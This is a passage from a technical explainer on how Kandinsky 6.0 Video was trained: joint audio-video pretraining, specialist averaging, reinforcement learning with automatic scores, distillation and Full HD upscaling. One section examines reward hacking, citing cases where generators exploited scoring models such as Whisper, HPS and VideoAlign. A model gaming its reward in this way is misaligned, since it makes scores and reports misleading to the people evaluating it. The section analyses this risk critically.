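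Lite and Pro may also differ here. According to the report's text, images from the set remained part of joint training, but its table of settings lists images as 1 percent of Pro's joint training and zero for Lite. If the table is right, Lite trained on these images only before the two streams were connected, and could later have lost some of what it learned from them.

### Training each stream alone

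In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training software then adjusts the weights once. The two model sizes followed the same training sequence with different numbers of steps.

| Stage | Steps for Lite | Steps for Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Audio stream, sound captions | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Audio stream, combined captions | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Video stream, combined captions | 20,000 | 14,000 |
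| Both streams | 57,500 | 49,000 |
| Both streams, 25% of samples with a first frame | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The video stream started from the weights of the version 5.0 Pro network, so Kandinsky Lab did not have to repeat that network's training. The Pro network had trained on images for 200,000 steps in batches of 16,384, or about 3.3 billion images counting repeats, before it trained on any video.

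The audio stream had no predecessor, so it needed a full course of training. Each batch in the first audio stage contained about 23 hours of sound, so Lite's audio stream processed about 910,000 hours in 40,000 steps. It went through the 40 million tracks at least four times.

Both streams then trained on the captions used in the joint stage, which describe picture and sound together. The video stream's old captions had been shorter and hadn't described sound, so it had to learn, for example, that "faint birdsong" in the sound description doesn't require a bird in the picture. The two streams could train in parallel because they weren't connected yet.

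### Joint training with separate noise levels

For the joint stage, the developers added the layers that connect the streams. Both streams could already generate something reasonable, but the link between them still had to be learned. Lite trained for 57,500 steps with 256 samples per batch, which is about 14.7 million samples, or roughly two passes through the matched segments. Some batches contained only video or only sound, which helps each stream keep what it had learned in separate training.

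The network received no caption for one training sample in ten, so it also learned to make predictions without text. Guidance like that in LTX-2 requires these predictions.

Since picture and sound go through the same steps in ordinary generation, the obvious way to train would be to give both the same noise level t. Kandinsky Lab drew a separate level for each:

video mixture = (1 − t_v)·video + t_v·noise

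audio mixture = (1 − t_a)·sound + t_a·noise

Suppose the clip of the pirate captain gets t_v = 1 and t_a = 0. The video stream receives pure noise, while the audio stream receives the clean shout "Land ahead!" Only the audio contains information about when the captain's mouth opens, so the network has to use the connecting layers to predict the mouth correctly.

The earlier example, with a clean value of either 2 or −2 and noise of −1, shows how much this can help. Here 2 stands for an open mouth and −2 for a closed one. Without the sound, the network can only predict the average direction, −1, and the squared error is 4 in either case. If the clean sound contains an open vowel at that moment, the network can predict the right direction, −3, and the error falls to 0. Training therefore strengthens the connection that carried the information.

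If the two streams shared a noise level, the sound would also be pure noise, and no change to the connecting layers could bring the error below 4. At low noise levels, both streams would be almost clean, and the network could denoise each largely without the other. Separate noise levels give the network many more examples in which one stream contains information that the other lacks.

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* briefly explains that generating video from sound (t_a = 0) or sound from video (t_v = 0) requires separate levels. Neither task is among the two modes Sber released, so users benefit only indirectly, if the connecting layers learned more from this training. A drawback is that much of the training goes into combinations of levels that ordinary generation never reaches. The developers don't compare the method with training at a shared level, so the argument for it is plausible but untested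 in this model.

Almost all the video samples in joint training were landscape, assuming the table of training settings lists width before height, as the report does for output sizes. Landscape samples of 768 by 512 pixels made up 97.3 percent, portrait samples 2.4 percent and square ones 0.3 percent. In the final stage of pretraining, portrait samples fell to 0.1 percent and there were no square ones. The video stream was trained on a more even mix in version 5.0, but the model learned to link picture and sound almost entirely from landscape clips. Synchronization could therefore be weaker in portrait and square video.

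Even the normal landscape output, at 864 by 480 pixels, is slightly wider than any clip in pretraining, with 54 columns of tokens against a maximum of 48.

### Learning to start from a picture

The last stage of pretraining introduced the first-frame mode for a quarter of the samples. The other three quarters still began from text alone, so that the model would keep its ability to generate without a first frame.

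The 116,000 starting frames had to pass several automatic checks for blur, poor exposure and other faults. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, then checked that the main object was clearly visible and that the frame showed the beginning of an action or a pause in it. For example, a frame could show a raised hammer but not one in mid-swing.

This selection makes sense because people usually upload pictures of a settled scene for the model to continue. But it deliberately excluded examples that start at the peak of an action, such as a dancer in mid-leap, and a user might upload a picture like that too. The developers report no comparison with a looser selection.

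### Eleven specialists, first for picture and then for sound

Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but also teaches it to imitate average footage. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training on a small set of excellent clips. For version 6.0, technical screeners and cinematography experts judged the candidates on composition, clarity of sound, the match between sound and picture, and lip-sync. Selection was also severe for the previous generation, version 5.0, where only 2,833 of 93,296 candidate scenes met the strict criteria.

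Kandinsky Lab divided the new clips into 11 subjects and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each.

| Subject | Scenes for picture quality | Scenes for synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| People in action | 1,410 | 1,460 |
| People speaking | 493 | 1,069 |
| Cartoons | 550 | 998 |
| Animals | 591 | 840 |
| Nature | 214 | 668 |
| Food | 347 | 662 |
| Architecture | 147 | 474 |
| Music | 466 | 466 |
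| Technology | 139 | 368 |
| Interiors | 147 | 357 |
| Art | 159 | 307 |
| Total in the report | 4,663 | 7,686 |

The second column adds up to 7,669, a small discrepancy in the report. Version 5.0 used nine subjects. The new division separates speech from other human action and adds music, two changes that reflect the model's new ability to generate sound.

The first round concerned only picture quality. The developers kept the audio stream and the connecting layers fixed and ignored errors in the sound, so a beautiful clip could improve the picture without damaging what the model had learned about speech. They stopped after 7,000 steps, when the picture looked best and the model had not yet begun to overfit, that is, to memorize its examples and get worse at everything else. The risk of overfitting was considerable because even with one clip per step, 7,000 steps would train the technology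 specialist on each of its 139 scenes about 50 times.

In the second round, each specialist continued separately for 5,000 steps on the larger set, this time with every part of the network open to change. The adjustments to the audio parts were ten times smaller than those to the video stream, again to protect the sound. The training loss had three terms:

loss = 0.85·(video loss) + 0.15·(audio loss) + 1.0·(face loss)

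The face loss is the video loss computed only on the part of the latent that contains a face. Without it, an error in the lips counts no more than an equal error in the sky, although viewers notice it far more. The mouth then has very little influence on training because it fills so little of the frame. For a frame of 768 by 512 pixels, the latent has 64 × 96 = 6,144 cells, and a face 96 pixels wide and 128 pixels high covers 192 of them, or about 3 percent.

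How strongly the new term corrects this depends on whether the face loss is averaged over the face alone or over the whole frame, which the report doesn't specify. An error in one of these face cells counts about 39 times as much as one in the background if the average is over the face alone, but only 2.2 times as much if it is over the whole frame.

The face loss compares the predicted face with the face in a real clip. It doesn't measure whether lips and speech match, though the experts had checked that they do in these clips. The loss also covers the eyes and skin, so part of its effect may be better faces in general. Any gain in lip-sync from this round could also come from the additional speech clips. Kandinsky Lab didn't report a version trained without the face loss, or one with a loss on the mouth alone.

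### Averaging the specialists into one model

A user who asks for a talking cartoon dog in a kitchen would not know which specialist to choose. Kandinsky Lab therefore merged all 11 into a single model by averaging each weight:

final weight = (weight in specialist 1 + … + weight in specialist 11) / 11

The result, known as a model soup, is the same size as one specialist and runs just as fast.

Averaging the specialists works because each started from the same pretrained model and changed it only slightly, so a given weight has much the same role in all of them. Two networks that started from different random weights might store their knowledge about hands in different places, and averaging them would probably destroy it.

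For example, a weight might start at 0.50 and need to increase by 0.02 for better lighting and cleaner motion. All three specialists learn this increase, but peculiarities in each one's few hundred clips also shift the weight by +0.03 for animals, −0.02 for food and −0.01 for speech. Their weights are then 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51, which average 0.52. The shared improvement remains and the peculiarities cancel out. In a real network they cancel only partly, but this is enough to explain how averaging several overfitted models can produce a better one.

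Averaging also weakens useful knowledge that only one specialist has. If only one specialist makes a change that matters for speech, an eleventh of that change remains. Equal averaging gives the technology specialist, with 368 scenes in the second round, as much influence as the specialist for people in action, with 1,460.

Averaging has some experimental support, unlike the face loss or the separate noise levels, but the evidence comes from the previous generation. *Kandinsky 5.0* compared an average of specialist video models with a single model fine-tuned on all the clips at once. The individual specialists overfitted and produced visible faults, but in internal side-by-side tests their average beat the single model on picture quality, consistency of motion and absence of faults, and followed the prompt equally well. The report gives no percentages.

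For images, the developers also compared ways of weighting the specialists. Equal weights and weights based on the square root of each dataset's size both worked better than weights proportional to size. Dividing each subject into two to nine narrower groups gave the best images. Kandinsky 6.0 Video uses the simpler method, with one specialist per subject and equal weights. These tests all used silent models, so they offer no direct evidence that averaging preserves lip-sync or speech quality.

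## Improving speech and synchronization with reinforcement learning

All training up to this point compared the model's predictions with real clips, so the flow-matching loss didn't measure mistakes in finished clips that the model generated, such as the pirate captain shouting "Lend a hand!" when the prompt asked for "Land ahead!" Reinforcement learning can detect such mistakes because it scores the model's own clips and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

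Kandinsky Lab's method comes from *OmniNFT* (2026), by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who developed it for LTX-2. NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning, meaning the model also learns from its worse clips. For prompts, Kandinsky Lab used the captions of 2,984 clips from the fine-tuning collection. The model received each prompt in Russian or English with equal probability, without a first frame. Clips with speech came up 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, to provide enough material for the speech scores.

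For each prompt, Pro generated ten clips and Lite eight, at 768 by 512 pixels and in 20 steps. Generation was deterministic after the starting noise, so the clips in a group differed only because their starting noise did. In one clip the captain might shout the right words with his mouth closed, while in another he might move his lips perfectly but garble the line.

### Eight automatic scores

Other AI models then scored each clip. Kandinsky Lab used eight scores in three branches, listed here with their weights.

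| Branch | Score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video (2.5 in total) | HPSv3 | 1.5 | How much people would like the frames as images |
| | VideoAlign | 1.0 | Picture quality, motion and fit with the prompt, learned from human ratings of generated video |
| Audio (2.0) | CLAP | 1.0 | How well the sound fits its written description |
| | Audiobox Aesthetics | 0.5 | How well produced and enjoyable the sound is |
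| | Whisper | 0.5 | How closely a speech recognizer's transcript matches the requested words |
| Synchronization (2.75) | LatentSync | 1.5 | How well the lips match the speech, with a deduction for unintelligible words |
| | AV-Align | 0.75 | Whether sounds begin when movement in the picture peaks |
| | AV-desync | 0.5 | How far sound and picture drift apart in time |

The Whisper score is 1 minus the word error rate, with a minimum of zero. If the captain has a line of eight words and the recognizer gets two of them wrong, the word error rate is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. This score also enters the lip-sync score:

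final lip-sync score = lip-sync × (0.5 + 0.5 × Whisper score)

With a lip-sync score of 0.8, the result is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.70. Perfectly intelligible speech would give 0.80, and gibberish would give 0.40. The deduction lowers the reward for moving the lips convincingly over nonsense. It also gives the speech recognizer more influence than its own weight of 0.5 suggests, because the recognizer's output scales the lip-sync score, which has the joint highest weight of the eight scores.

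### Comparing clips within a group

A two-word shout is easier to generate than a long sentence, so a raw score is a poor measure of how good a particular attempt was. The training software therefore subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary across the whole batch. This gives the clip's advantage on that score. For example, if a clip has a Whisper score of 0.9, its group averages 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the advantage is 1. The Whisper score has a weight of 0.5, so this advantage adds 0.5 to the total.

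This division can amplify small differences when all the clips are about equally good. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a clip that scores only 0.01 above average would also get an advantage of 1, although the difference may be noise in the scoring model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) links this amplification to image models whose scores rose while their pictures got worse. Kandinsky Lab never divides by less than 0.1, which reduces the advantage in this example to 0.1.

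### Why synchronization scores go to both streams

Zhang and colleagues showed why the simplest approach, training the whole network on the sum of all eight advantages, works badly. They generated 1,400 clips, eight for each of 175 prompts, and scored picture and sound separately. In nearly half of the clips, one was better than the group average and the other worse. In one of their examples, the picture's advantage is −0.4 and the sound's is +0.3. The sum is −0.1, so training on it would discourage good sound because it came with a poor picture.

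The video stream therefore receives the video scores, and the audio stream receives the audio scores. Both also receive the synchronization scores, because these depend on the relation between picture and sound. If a clink comes a tenth of a second after the hammer lands, the audio stream could move the sound earlier or the video stream could make the hammer land later, and the score doesn't indicate which stream should change.

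Suppose a clip of the hammering scene has weighted advantages of +1.0 for the picture, −0.5 for the sound and +1.5 for synchronization. The two streams get:

video advantage = 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5

audio advantage = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0

The software limits each advantage to the range from −5 to 5 and converts it into a reward between 0 and 1 for every token in that stream:

token reward = (advantage/5 + 1) / 2

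The video tokens get a reward of (2.5/5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the audio tokens get 0.60. A reward of 0.5 is neutral. This clip's sound was worse than average on its own, but its timing was good enough for training to encourage it slightly.

In Zhang and colleagues' test on LTX-2, separating the advantages reduced desynchronization from 0.412 to 0.322. It also improved JavisScore, a synchronization measure not used as a reward, from 0.185 to 0.199. Audio quality fell slightly, from 5.523 to 5.399.

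Synchronization scores still aren't fully comparable across clips, because some clips are harder to judge than others. One may show the hammer in close-up, while in another a hand hides the point of contact. *AV-GRPO* (2026), a later method for the same kind of model, starts from this observation and divides the problem into cases where either the picture or the sound serves as a fixed reference for the other. In Kandinsky Lab's groups, both vary at once.

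### Moving the model towards its better clips

Training then works much like ordinary flow matching, but uses the model's own clips instead of real ones. The software adds noise to a generated clip at a level chosen from the 8 noisiest of the 20 steps. The network then predicts the clean clip from the noisy version.

Three versions of the network make this prediction. The first is the current model, which is being trained. The second is a copy that follows the current model with a slight delay. The third is the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, which stays fixed.

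The software uses the current and older predictions to construct a positive and a negative prediction:

positive = current

negative = 2 × older − current

The negative prediction is the mirror image of the current one, with the older prediction in the middle. If the current model moves towards the generated clip, the negative prediction moves away from it by the same amount. The loss compares both with the clip, using the token reward r:

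loss = r × (positive − clip)² + (1 − r) × (negative − clip)²

Take one number in the latent. Its value in the generated clip is 2, and the older model predicts 1.5. For r = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the current model predicts 1.75, halfway towards the clip. For r = 0.5 it is lowest at 1.5, so nothing changes. For r = 0.25 it is lowest at 1.25, and the model learns to move away from the clip. (Kandinsky Lab also divides each error by its average size, which affects the distance but not the initial direction.)

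*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) points out that the contrast between good and bad clips supplies a direction for improvement. Fine-tuning on only the best clips would be simpler, but it would discard the negative examples. The idea of using this contrast comes from *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for flow-matching models. The approach is also appealing because training needs only the finished clip and its scores, so it doesn't have to calculate how likely the model was to take each step in generating the clip.

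### A small adapter and a weak anchor

Kandinsky Lab left Pro's 29 billion weights unchanged and trained a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries. The adapter adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have only 131,072 entries. Kandinsky Lab added adapters to the attention and feed-forward layers in both streams and to the layers that connect the streams. Pro's adapter has 199 million weights, or 0.69 percent of the model, and Lite's has 47 million, or 1.57 percent.

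A second term in the loss penalizes the squared difference between the current model's predictions and those of the fixed model. This is meant to keep the model from losing what it learned earlier as it is trained for higher scores. The penalty has a weight of only 0.0001, so it has little effect unless the predictions differ greatly. The small size of the adapter probably limits the changes more.

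### Protecting the sound and emphasizing its sources

Training adjusts weights according to gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In the layers where video tokens attend to audio tokens, the video loss also produces gradients for the audio stream. Training the model to improve how a wave looks could therefore change weights that the audio stream needs to produce a clear voice.

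The remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call gradient surgery, is to shrink these gradients before they reach the audio stream. In Pro, Kandinsky Lab removed them entirely in the first of the 60 transformer blocks, kept 10 percent in the next ten and 30 percent in the last ten, and left them unchanged in the rest. Lite uses a similar schedule adjusted for its 32 blocks.

These settings differ considerably from the original method. Zhang and colleagues reduced gradients only in the first ten blocks of LTX-2, and by their formula the default setting removes just a tenth of the gradient. They left the deep blocks alone so that the synchronization scores could influence them without restriction. When they reduced gradients in the deep blocks instead, picture quality, sound quality and synchronization all got worse. Kandinsky Lab reduces gradients in the blocks that matter most for synchronization.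 Its developers say the zones found in LTX-2 did not transfer to their models, so they measured where gradients leaked and where cutting the connection harmed synchronization. They don't report how the model performs with other schedules.

In the last change, Kandinsky Lab gives up to 1.5 times the normal weight to the parts of the picture that audio tokens attend to most. Unlike the face loss in fine-tuning, this method needs no separate face detector and also works for objects such as hammers and guitars. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a moderate emphasis worked best overall. A stronger one improved synchronization slightly further but lowered the picture quality score from 3.326 to 2.977.

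### Fewer wrong words

The clearest result is in speech. Kandinsky Lab generated three clips for each of 64 prompts not used in training. It also tested Pro on 100 of the Harvard sentences, a public collection of short English sentences for testing speech equipment.

| Test | Word error rate before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, 64 prompts | 0.235 | 0.124 | 47% |
| Lite, 64 prompts | 0.179 | 0.127 | 29% |
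| Pro, 100 Harvard sentences | 0.251 | 0.180 | 28% |

On the 64 prompts, Pro's error rate fell from almost one in four words to one in eight. Before this stage, Pro made more errors than Lite despite being nearly ten times as large, but afterwards their error rates were practically equal. All three reductions are statistically significant.

The effect on Russian speech is less clear. The Harvard sentences are in English, and Kandinsky Lab gives no separate error rate for Russian. During training, the scoring models always received English information about the clip, even when the prompt was in Russian. If a Russian prompt contained a Russian line, comparing the transcript of the clip's speech with an English text would have given all ten clips a score near zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The developers may have handled spoken lines separately, but they don't describe how.

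People also compared clips from before and after reinforcement learning. On speech-focused prompts, they preferred the new model's synchronization in 41 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 17 percent. The other 42 percent were ties. Picture quality and realism of motion improved too. On general prompts, the picture improved most, and the sound improved more moderately.

Ratings also improved for clips that start from a given picture, including ratings of synchronization, and these clips had fewer unwanted scene changes. This stage of training never used starting pictures, so what the model learned carried over to a different task.

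### Could the model be exploiting its scores?

Whisper-large-v3, the speech recognizer used to measure the reduction in errors, was also one of the eight rewards. The model had therefore been trained to produce speech that Whisper transcribes correctly, and it might have learned pronunciations that reduce Whisper's errors without being easier for people to understand.

The Harvard test addresses only part of this concern, by showing that the model didn't just learn to say the sentences in its training prompts. But Kandinsky Lab doesn't mention a different recognizer for this test, so it was probably Whisper again. If the model had learned to exploit Whisper, its scores would improve on any sentence, including new ones.

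*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes a related problem in which speech generators trained on a recognizer's score tend to slow down, because slow speech is easier to transcribe. The paper adds a penalty for clips that are much longer or shorter than others in the group. None of Kandinsky's eight scores measures speaking rate directly, although a five-second clip limits how slowly a long line can be spoken. If Kandinsky's speech slowed down in this way, the captain's words would be easier to understand, but he might sound unnaturally slow.

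There is strong evidence that image models exploit the scores they are trained on. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on several scores. Training on HPS, a human-preference score from the same family as HPSv3, led to garish colours. Under every score they tried, the images developed faults such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets, which the scoring models often failed to detect. When HPS compared images with and without such faults, it scored the clean image higher only 53 percent of the time. *Pref-GRPO* describes a similar failure, in which the images became oversaturated at around step 160 but the HPSv2 score kept rising.

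Video models have this problem too. In *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), training on HPSv3 alone made videos more static, presumably because a score designed for single images doesn't reward movement. Adding a score for motion counteracted this. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) trained a video model using VideoAlign scores as the reward. A pull towards the starting model typically improved the picture but lowered the reward, which suggests that some of the reward had come from exploiting VideoAlign. Kandinsky Lab uses both HPSv3 and VideoAlign, with a weak pull towards the starting model.

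Two of the synchronization scores are also questionable. *SyncReward* (Guan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with professional ratings of 1,000 generated clips. For pairs of speech clips, AV-Align matched the raters' choice of the better-synchronized clip 51.8 percent of the time. Synchformer, the network behind Zhang and colleagues' desynchronization score and probably Kandinsky's too, reached 60.4 percent. Training LTX-2.3 on AV-Align alone raised that score from 0.306 to 0.420, but three other measures of synchronization got worse. Guan and colleagues didn't test the lip-sync network that has the highest weight in Kandinsky's synchronization branch.

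Training on an imperfect score can still help. In the same experiments, the human preference score was 41 percent for the model trained on AV-Align and 45 percent for the one trained on Synchformer, compared with 32 percent for the original LTX-2.3, although these figures are provisional. The model trained on a score learned from human ratings of generated clips reached 66 percent.

Using several scores together makes exploitation harder, because a trick that raises one often lowers another. A motionless video might score well on HPSv3 but would do badly on VideoAlign's motion score. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* credits this balance with preventing the problem, whereas Hong and colleagues found that combining two scores only partly solved it. Even with several scores, the choice of test matters, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. Ordinary reinforcement learning on LTX-2 reduced desynchronization,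 one of the rewards, from 0.569 to 0.412, but JavisScore, which was not used in training, fell from 0.192 to 0.185. Both measures improved only with the separate advantages and the other changes.

The way Kandinsky Lab chose the final version offers little additional protection. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping training early can avoid the worst exploitation in image models. But Kandinsky Lab chose the version with the highest total reward, averaged over five rounds of training. If quality had begun to fall while the scores kept rising, this rule would have favoured a later, worse version.

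The human ratings are therefore the best evidence that the improvement is real. Raters would see the known failures as stiff movement, garish colours or deformed hands, yet they preferred the new model's motion and picture quality as well as its synchronization. The ratings are weaker evidence for the size of the gain in speech. The closest measure to word error rate was a question about which clip's sound better followed the prompt, with wrong words counted as errors. On the speech prompts, no comparison favoured the old model, but most were ties and the overall gain was small.

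Kandinsky Lab later tested the finished models with Qwen3-ASR, a recognizer that wasn't used in the rewards, and found word error rates of 0.117 for Pro and 0.103 for Lite on a different set of prompts. So Whisper isn't the only recognizer that can transcribe most of the speech correctly. But the developers didn't run this test on the model from before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much of the 47 percent reduction would remain with an independent recognizer. Transcribing the old and new clips of the same 64 prompts with Qwen3-ASR would measure this.

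## Cutting the number of steps and reaching Full HD

After reinforcement learning, the model still needs 100 function evaluations to generate a clip. Kandinsky Lab trained a faster version that needs 10, and a separate model that upscales the clips to Full HD.

The 100 evaluations are probably 50 steps with two evaluations each, one with the prompt and one without, because guidance uses the difference between the two predictions. Ten large steps with the same network would give blurry clips, so distillation trains a faster version, the student, to get further with each evaluation by imitating the slower one, the teacher.

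### Why the team chose π-Flow

The developers tried seven distillation methods. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* explains their choice but gives no figures for the methods they rejected.

Distribution-matching methods train the student to generate clips that are, as a group, statistically similar to the teacher's. Individual clips don't have to match, so the student can do fairly well by generating only the most typical results, such as the same bearded captain on the same deck whatever the starting noise. Kandinsky Lab saw this loss of variety, called mode collapse, in its tests. These methods also needed many more graphics processors, partly because they have to estimate the student's distribution during training.

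Consistency methods train the student to predict the same finished clip from every point on the path from noise to clip. They were simpler, but they could change how things moved and which kinds of clips the model generated.

The team chose π-Flow, a method for image models introduced in *pi-Flow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It converged most reliably and stayed closest to the teacher's behaviour. The paper's results support the choice, though they don't cover video or sound. With only four evaluations per image, its student models roughly matched the teacher's quality and produced much more varied pictures than students trained by distribution matching.

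### Many small steps from one evaluation

In π-Flow, one evaluation produces a simple formula, called the policy, that gives directions for many small steps instead of just one. This is possible because the starting noise fully determines the path to the clip.

In the simplest kind of policy, called DX, the network predicts several estimates of the clean latent at once, each for a different noise level. The direction at any point then follows from basic arithmetic:

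direction = (x_t − clean estimate for t) / t

In the earlier example, the clean values are 2 and −2 and the starting noise is −1. An ordinary network predicts the average of the clean values, 0, and one full step ends there. A DX student starting from −1 can output two estimates in the same evaluation, 0 for t = 1 and −1.93 for t = 0.5, where −2 has become much more likely. The direction at t = 1 is (−1 − 0)/1 = −1, so half a step leads to −0.5. The direction there is (−0.5 + 1.93)/0.5 = 2.86, so the remaining half step leads to −1.93. This result is close to the clean value −2 and takes one evaluation instead of two.

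Kandinsky's student divides the path into ten equal parts. It runs one evaluation at the start of each part and takes 128 small steps in all. It learns from the teacher's guided predictions, so it doesn't need a second evaluation without the prompt.

In π-Flow, the student follows its own policy to a random point, and the teacher supplies the correct direction from there. Training compares the policy's direction with the teacher's, using the same squared error as flow matching. If the student saw only latents from the teacher's path, it would never learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it placed the hammer slightly too low in an early step, it would face a situation absent from training, and its next error could be larger. According to Chen and colleagues, training on the student's own path makes the worst-case error grow in proportion to the number of small steps rather than with its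 square.

Training the student on its own states depends on a teacher that can give good directions from unusual starting points. Kandinsky Lab introduced these states gradually. The first 1,000 of 4,000 training steps didn't use them, the next 1,000 mixed them with other states, and the last 2,000 used only them.

### Restoring the texture

The π-Flow student preserved the content and motion of the teacher's clips but lost fine texture and local contrast. It lost more detail as the number of evaluations fell, and more training of the same kind didn't reliably fix this. One likely reason is that the squared error again favours an average. If the student can't work out every line of wood grain on a plank in the teacher's clip, it gets the lowest error by producing a smooth surface.

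Kandinsky Lab therefore added an adversarial stage, which it calls Sim-LADD. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real clips from the student's. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that its clips look more real to the discriminator. A smooth plank is easy to identify as generated, but the grain only has to look realistic, even if it differs from the teacher's. The discriminator scores picture and sound separately.

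The software adds a little noise to each latent, real or generated, before the discriminator examines it. This keeps the discriminator from memorizing its examples. The settings in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* imply a median noise level of about 3 percent, low enough to leave fine texture visible.

In the original version of this method, the student removes the noise from a noised clip in one step. In Sim-LADD, it generates the clip from pure noise in ten evaluations, as it will for users, so the discriminator receives clips with the same faults users would see. To save memory, the developers backpropagated through only the last five evaluations, which gave comparable quality. This stage took 300 training steps of eight clips each, compared with 4,000 steps of 64 for π-Flow.

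### Is the faster model worse?

Raters compared clips from the distilled and full versions of Pro, judging about 200 or more pairs on each criterion. In the percentages below, a tie counts as half a preference for each version.

For clips generated from text alone, the full model averaged 51 percent and the distilled model 49 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant on any criterion. With 200 pairs and no ties, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the test rules out a large loss of quality but could miss a small one.

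For clips that start from a picture, raters preferred the distilled model to the full model by 57 to 43 percent on both fidelity to the picture and freedom from artifacts. Both differences were significant, but they may partly reflect the same improvement, because a face that changes identity counts against a clip on both criteria. Raters slightly preferred the full model on following the sound description, by 15 percent of comparisons to 8 with the rest ties, but this difference was not significant.

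Surprisingly, the student beat its teacher. π-Flow can't explain this, since the teacher limits what that method can achieve. The adversarial stage is a more likely cause because it used real clips, but the developers don't report a human test of the student from before that stage.

The comparison also can't detect a loss of variety. Each rater saw one clip from each version, so a model that produced the same excellent clip every time it was given the same prompt would have done well. A better test would generate many clips from one prompt and measure how much they differ. Kandinsky Lab gives no human comparison for the distilled Lite model.

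The distilled models generate standard-definition video about four to five times as fast as the full models. The speedup is less than tenfold mainly because the full models already skip many of their evaluations.

### From 864 × 480 to 1920 × 1080

The upscaling model can double or quadruple the height and width, but Full HD requires a factor of about 2.25. A landscape clip therefore goes through seven stages.

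1. Ordinary interpolation enlarges each frame by an eighth, to about 976 by 544 pixels. Both numbers are divisible by 16, as the autoencoder requires.
2. The K-VAE autoencoder turns the clip into 31 latent frames, each with 61 by 34 cells.
3. The software divides this grid into nine overlapping tiles, three across and three down. Each tile has 24 by 16 cells and covers the full five seconds.
4. A network called the latent upscaler doubles each tile to 48 by 32 cells. It only enlarges, so blur and other faults remain.
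5. A diffusion transformer, the SR-DiT, removes the faults and adds detail in two function evaluations per tile.
6. K-VAE decodes the tiles, and the software blends them into a video of 1952 by 1088 pixels.
7. Ordinary resizing reduces the result to 1920 by 1080. The frame isn't cropped, so objects end up about 1 percent narrower than in the original clip, which is too little to notice.

The latent upscaler mainly saves time, because the software encodes the clip only once instead of having to enlarge every tile as pixels and encode it again.

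The restoring transformer has 1.4 billion parameters and started from the Lite video model of Kandinsky 5.0, without the parts that process text. It begins with a mixture of the enlarged latent and noise:

starting latent = 0.71 × enlarged latent + 0.7 × noise

The noise hides much of the fine detail, including faults, but leaves the larger shapes recognizable. The transformer then moves from this mixture towards a clean, sharp latent in two evaluations. Each evaluation produces ten estimates for a DX policy, and the small steps between evaluations don't require running the transformer again.

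DX is the weaker of the two policies that Chen and colleagues tested, because its estimates don't adjust when the path deviates from the expected one. With a single evaluation per image, its best score was 4.44 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. The more complex policy scored 3.07. The difference may matter less in the upscaler, which starts from a nearly complete picture.

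Working in tiles reduces the computation. An enlarged tile has 47,616 tokens, so full attention within each of nine tiles would compare about 20 billion pairs in total. The whole 1952 by 1088 frame would have about 257,000 tokens and 66 billion pairs. But the transformer processes each tile separately, so it may restore the same strand of hair slightly differently in two neighbouring tiles. Blending hides the seam, though it could soften the detail there.

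The system can also produce 2560 by 1440 pixel video by quadrupling the size. For a landscape clip of 864 by 480 pixels, this uses 30 tiles and takes about 3.3 times as long.

### What the additional pixels contain

The model generates frames of 864 × 480 = 414,720 pixels. A Full HD frame has 1920 × 1080 = 2,073,600 pixels, exactly five times as many. The upscaler adds the extra detail without receiving the prompt or the sound.

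This usually works well for textures, because viewers don't know where each hair or blade of grass should be. The developers' examples show sharper hair, racket strings and jacket fabric, and the effect is stronger when the upscaler quadruples the size.

Small text is harder to upscale. A letter 8 pixels high in the generated clip becomes 18 pixels high in Full HD. If its strokes have already merged, the upscaler can sharpen them, but it has no information about which letter the prompt specified. It also had little lettering to learn from in the Kandinsky video collection, because the filters had removed scenes with a lot of text. A sign that is unreadable in the standard-definition clip will therefore probably stay unreadable in Full HD.

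Faces fall between the two. In a close-up, the generator has enough pixels to establish who the person is, and the upscaler adds skin texture and eyelashes. In a wide shot, a face might be 20 pixels across, with about four pixels for each eye. The upscaler can turn this into a convincing face, but the result may not look like the intended person. Lips have the same problem, because an upscaler that doesn't process sound can't correct a badly formed mouth to match a vowel. Anything that has to be legible or recognizable should be large in the frame when the clip is generated.

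The upscaler does not reuse the detail in a sharp first frame supplied by the user. The restoring transformer has an input for a high-quality first frame, but the released system leaves it empty. Even when the starting picture is a Full HD portrait, the upscaler has to generate the skin texture again.

This also means the transformer works under conditions that were rare in its training. In the first two training stages, the sharp first frame was missing from only 15 percent of samples. In the final stage, which distilled the transformer to two evaluations, the frame was apparently always present. The developers don't report how much this affects quality.

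### Learning from damaged videos

The upscaler learns restoration from pairs of poor and good versions of the same video. A generated clip has no good version, so Kandinsky Lab made the pairs by damaging good videos. It used 100,000 clips from a 4K collection, about 35,000 from the Kandinsky 5.0 collection, and 15,000 made by moving a virtual camera across high-resolution photographs.

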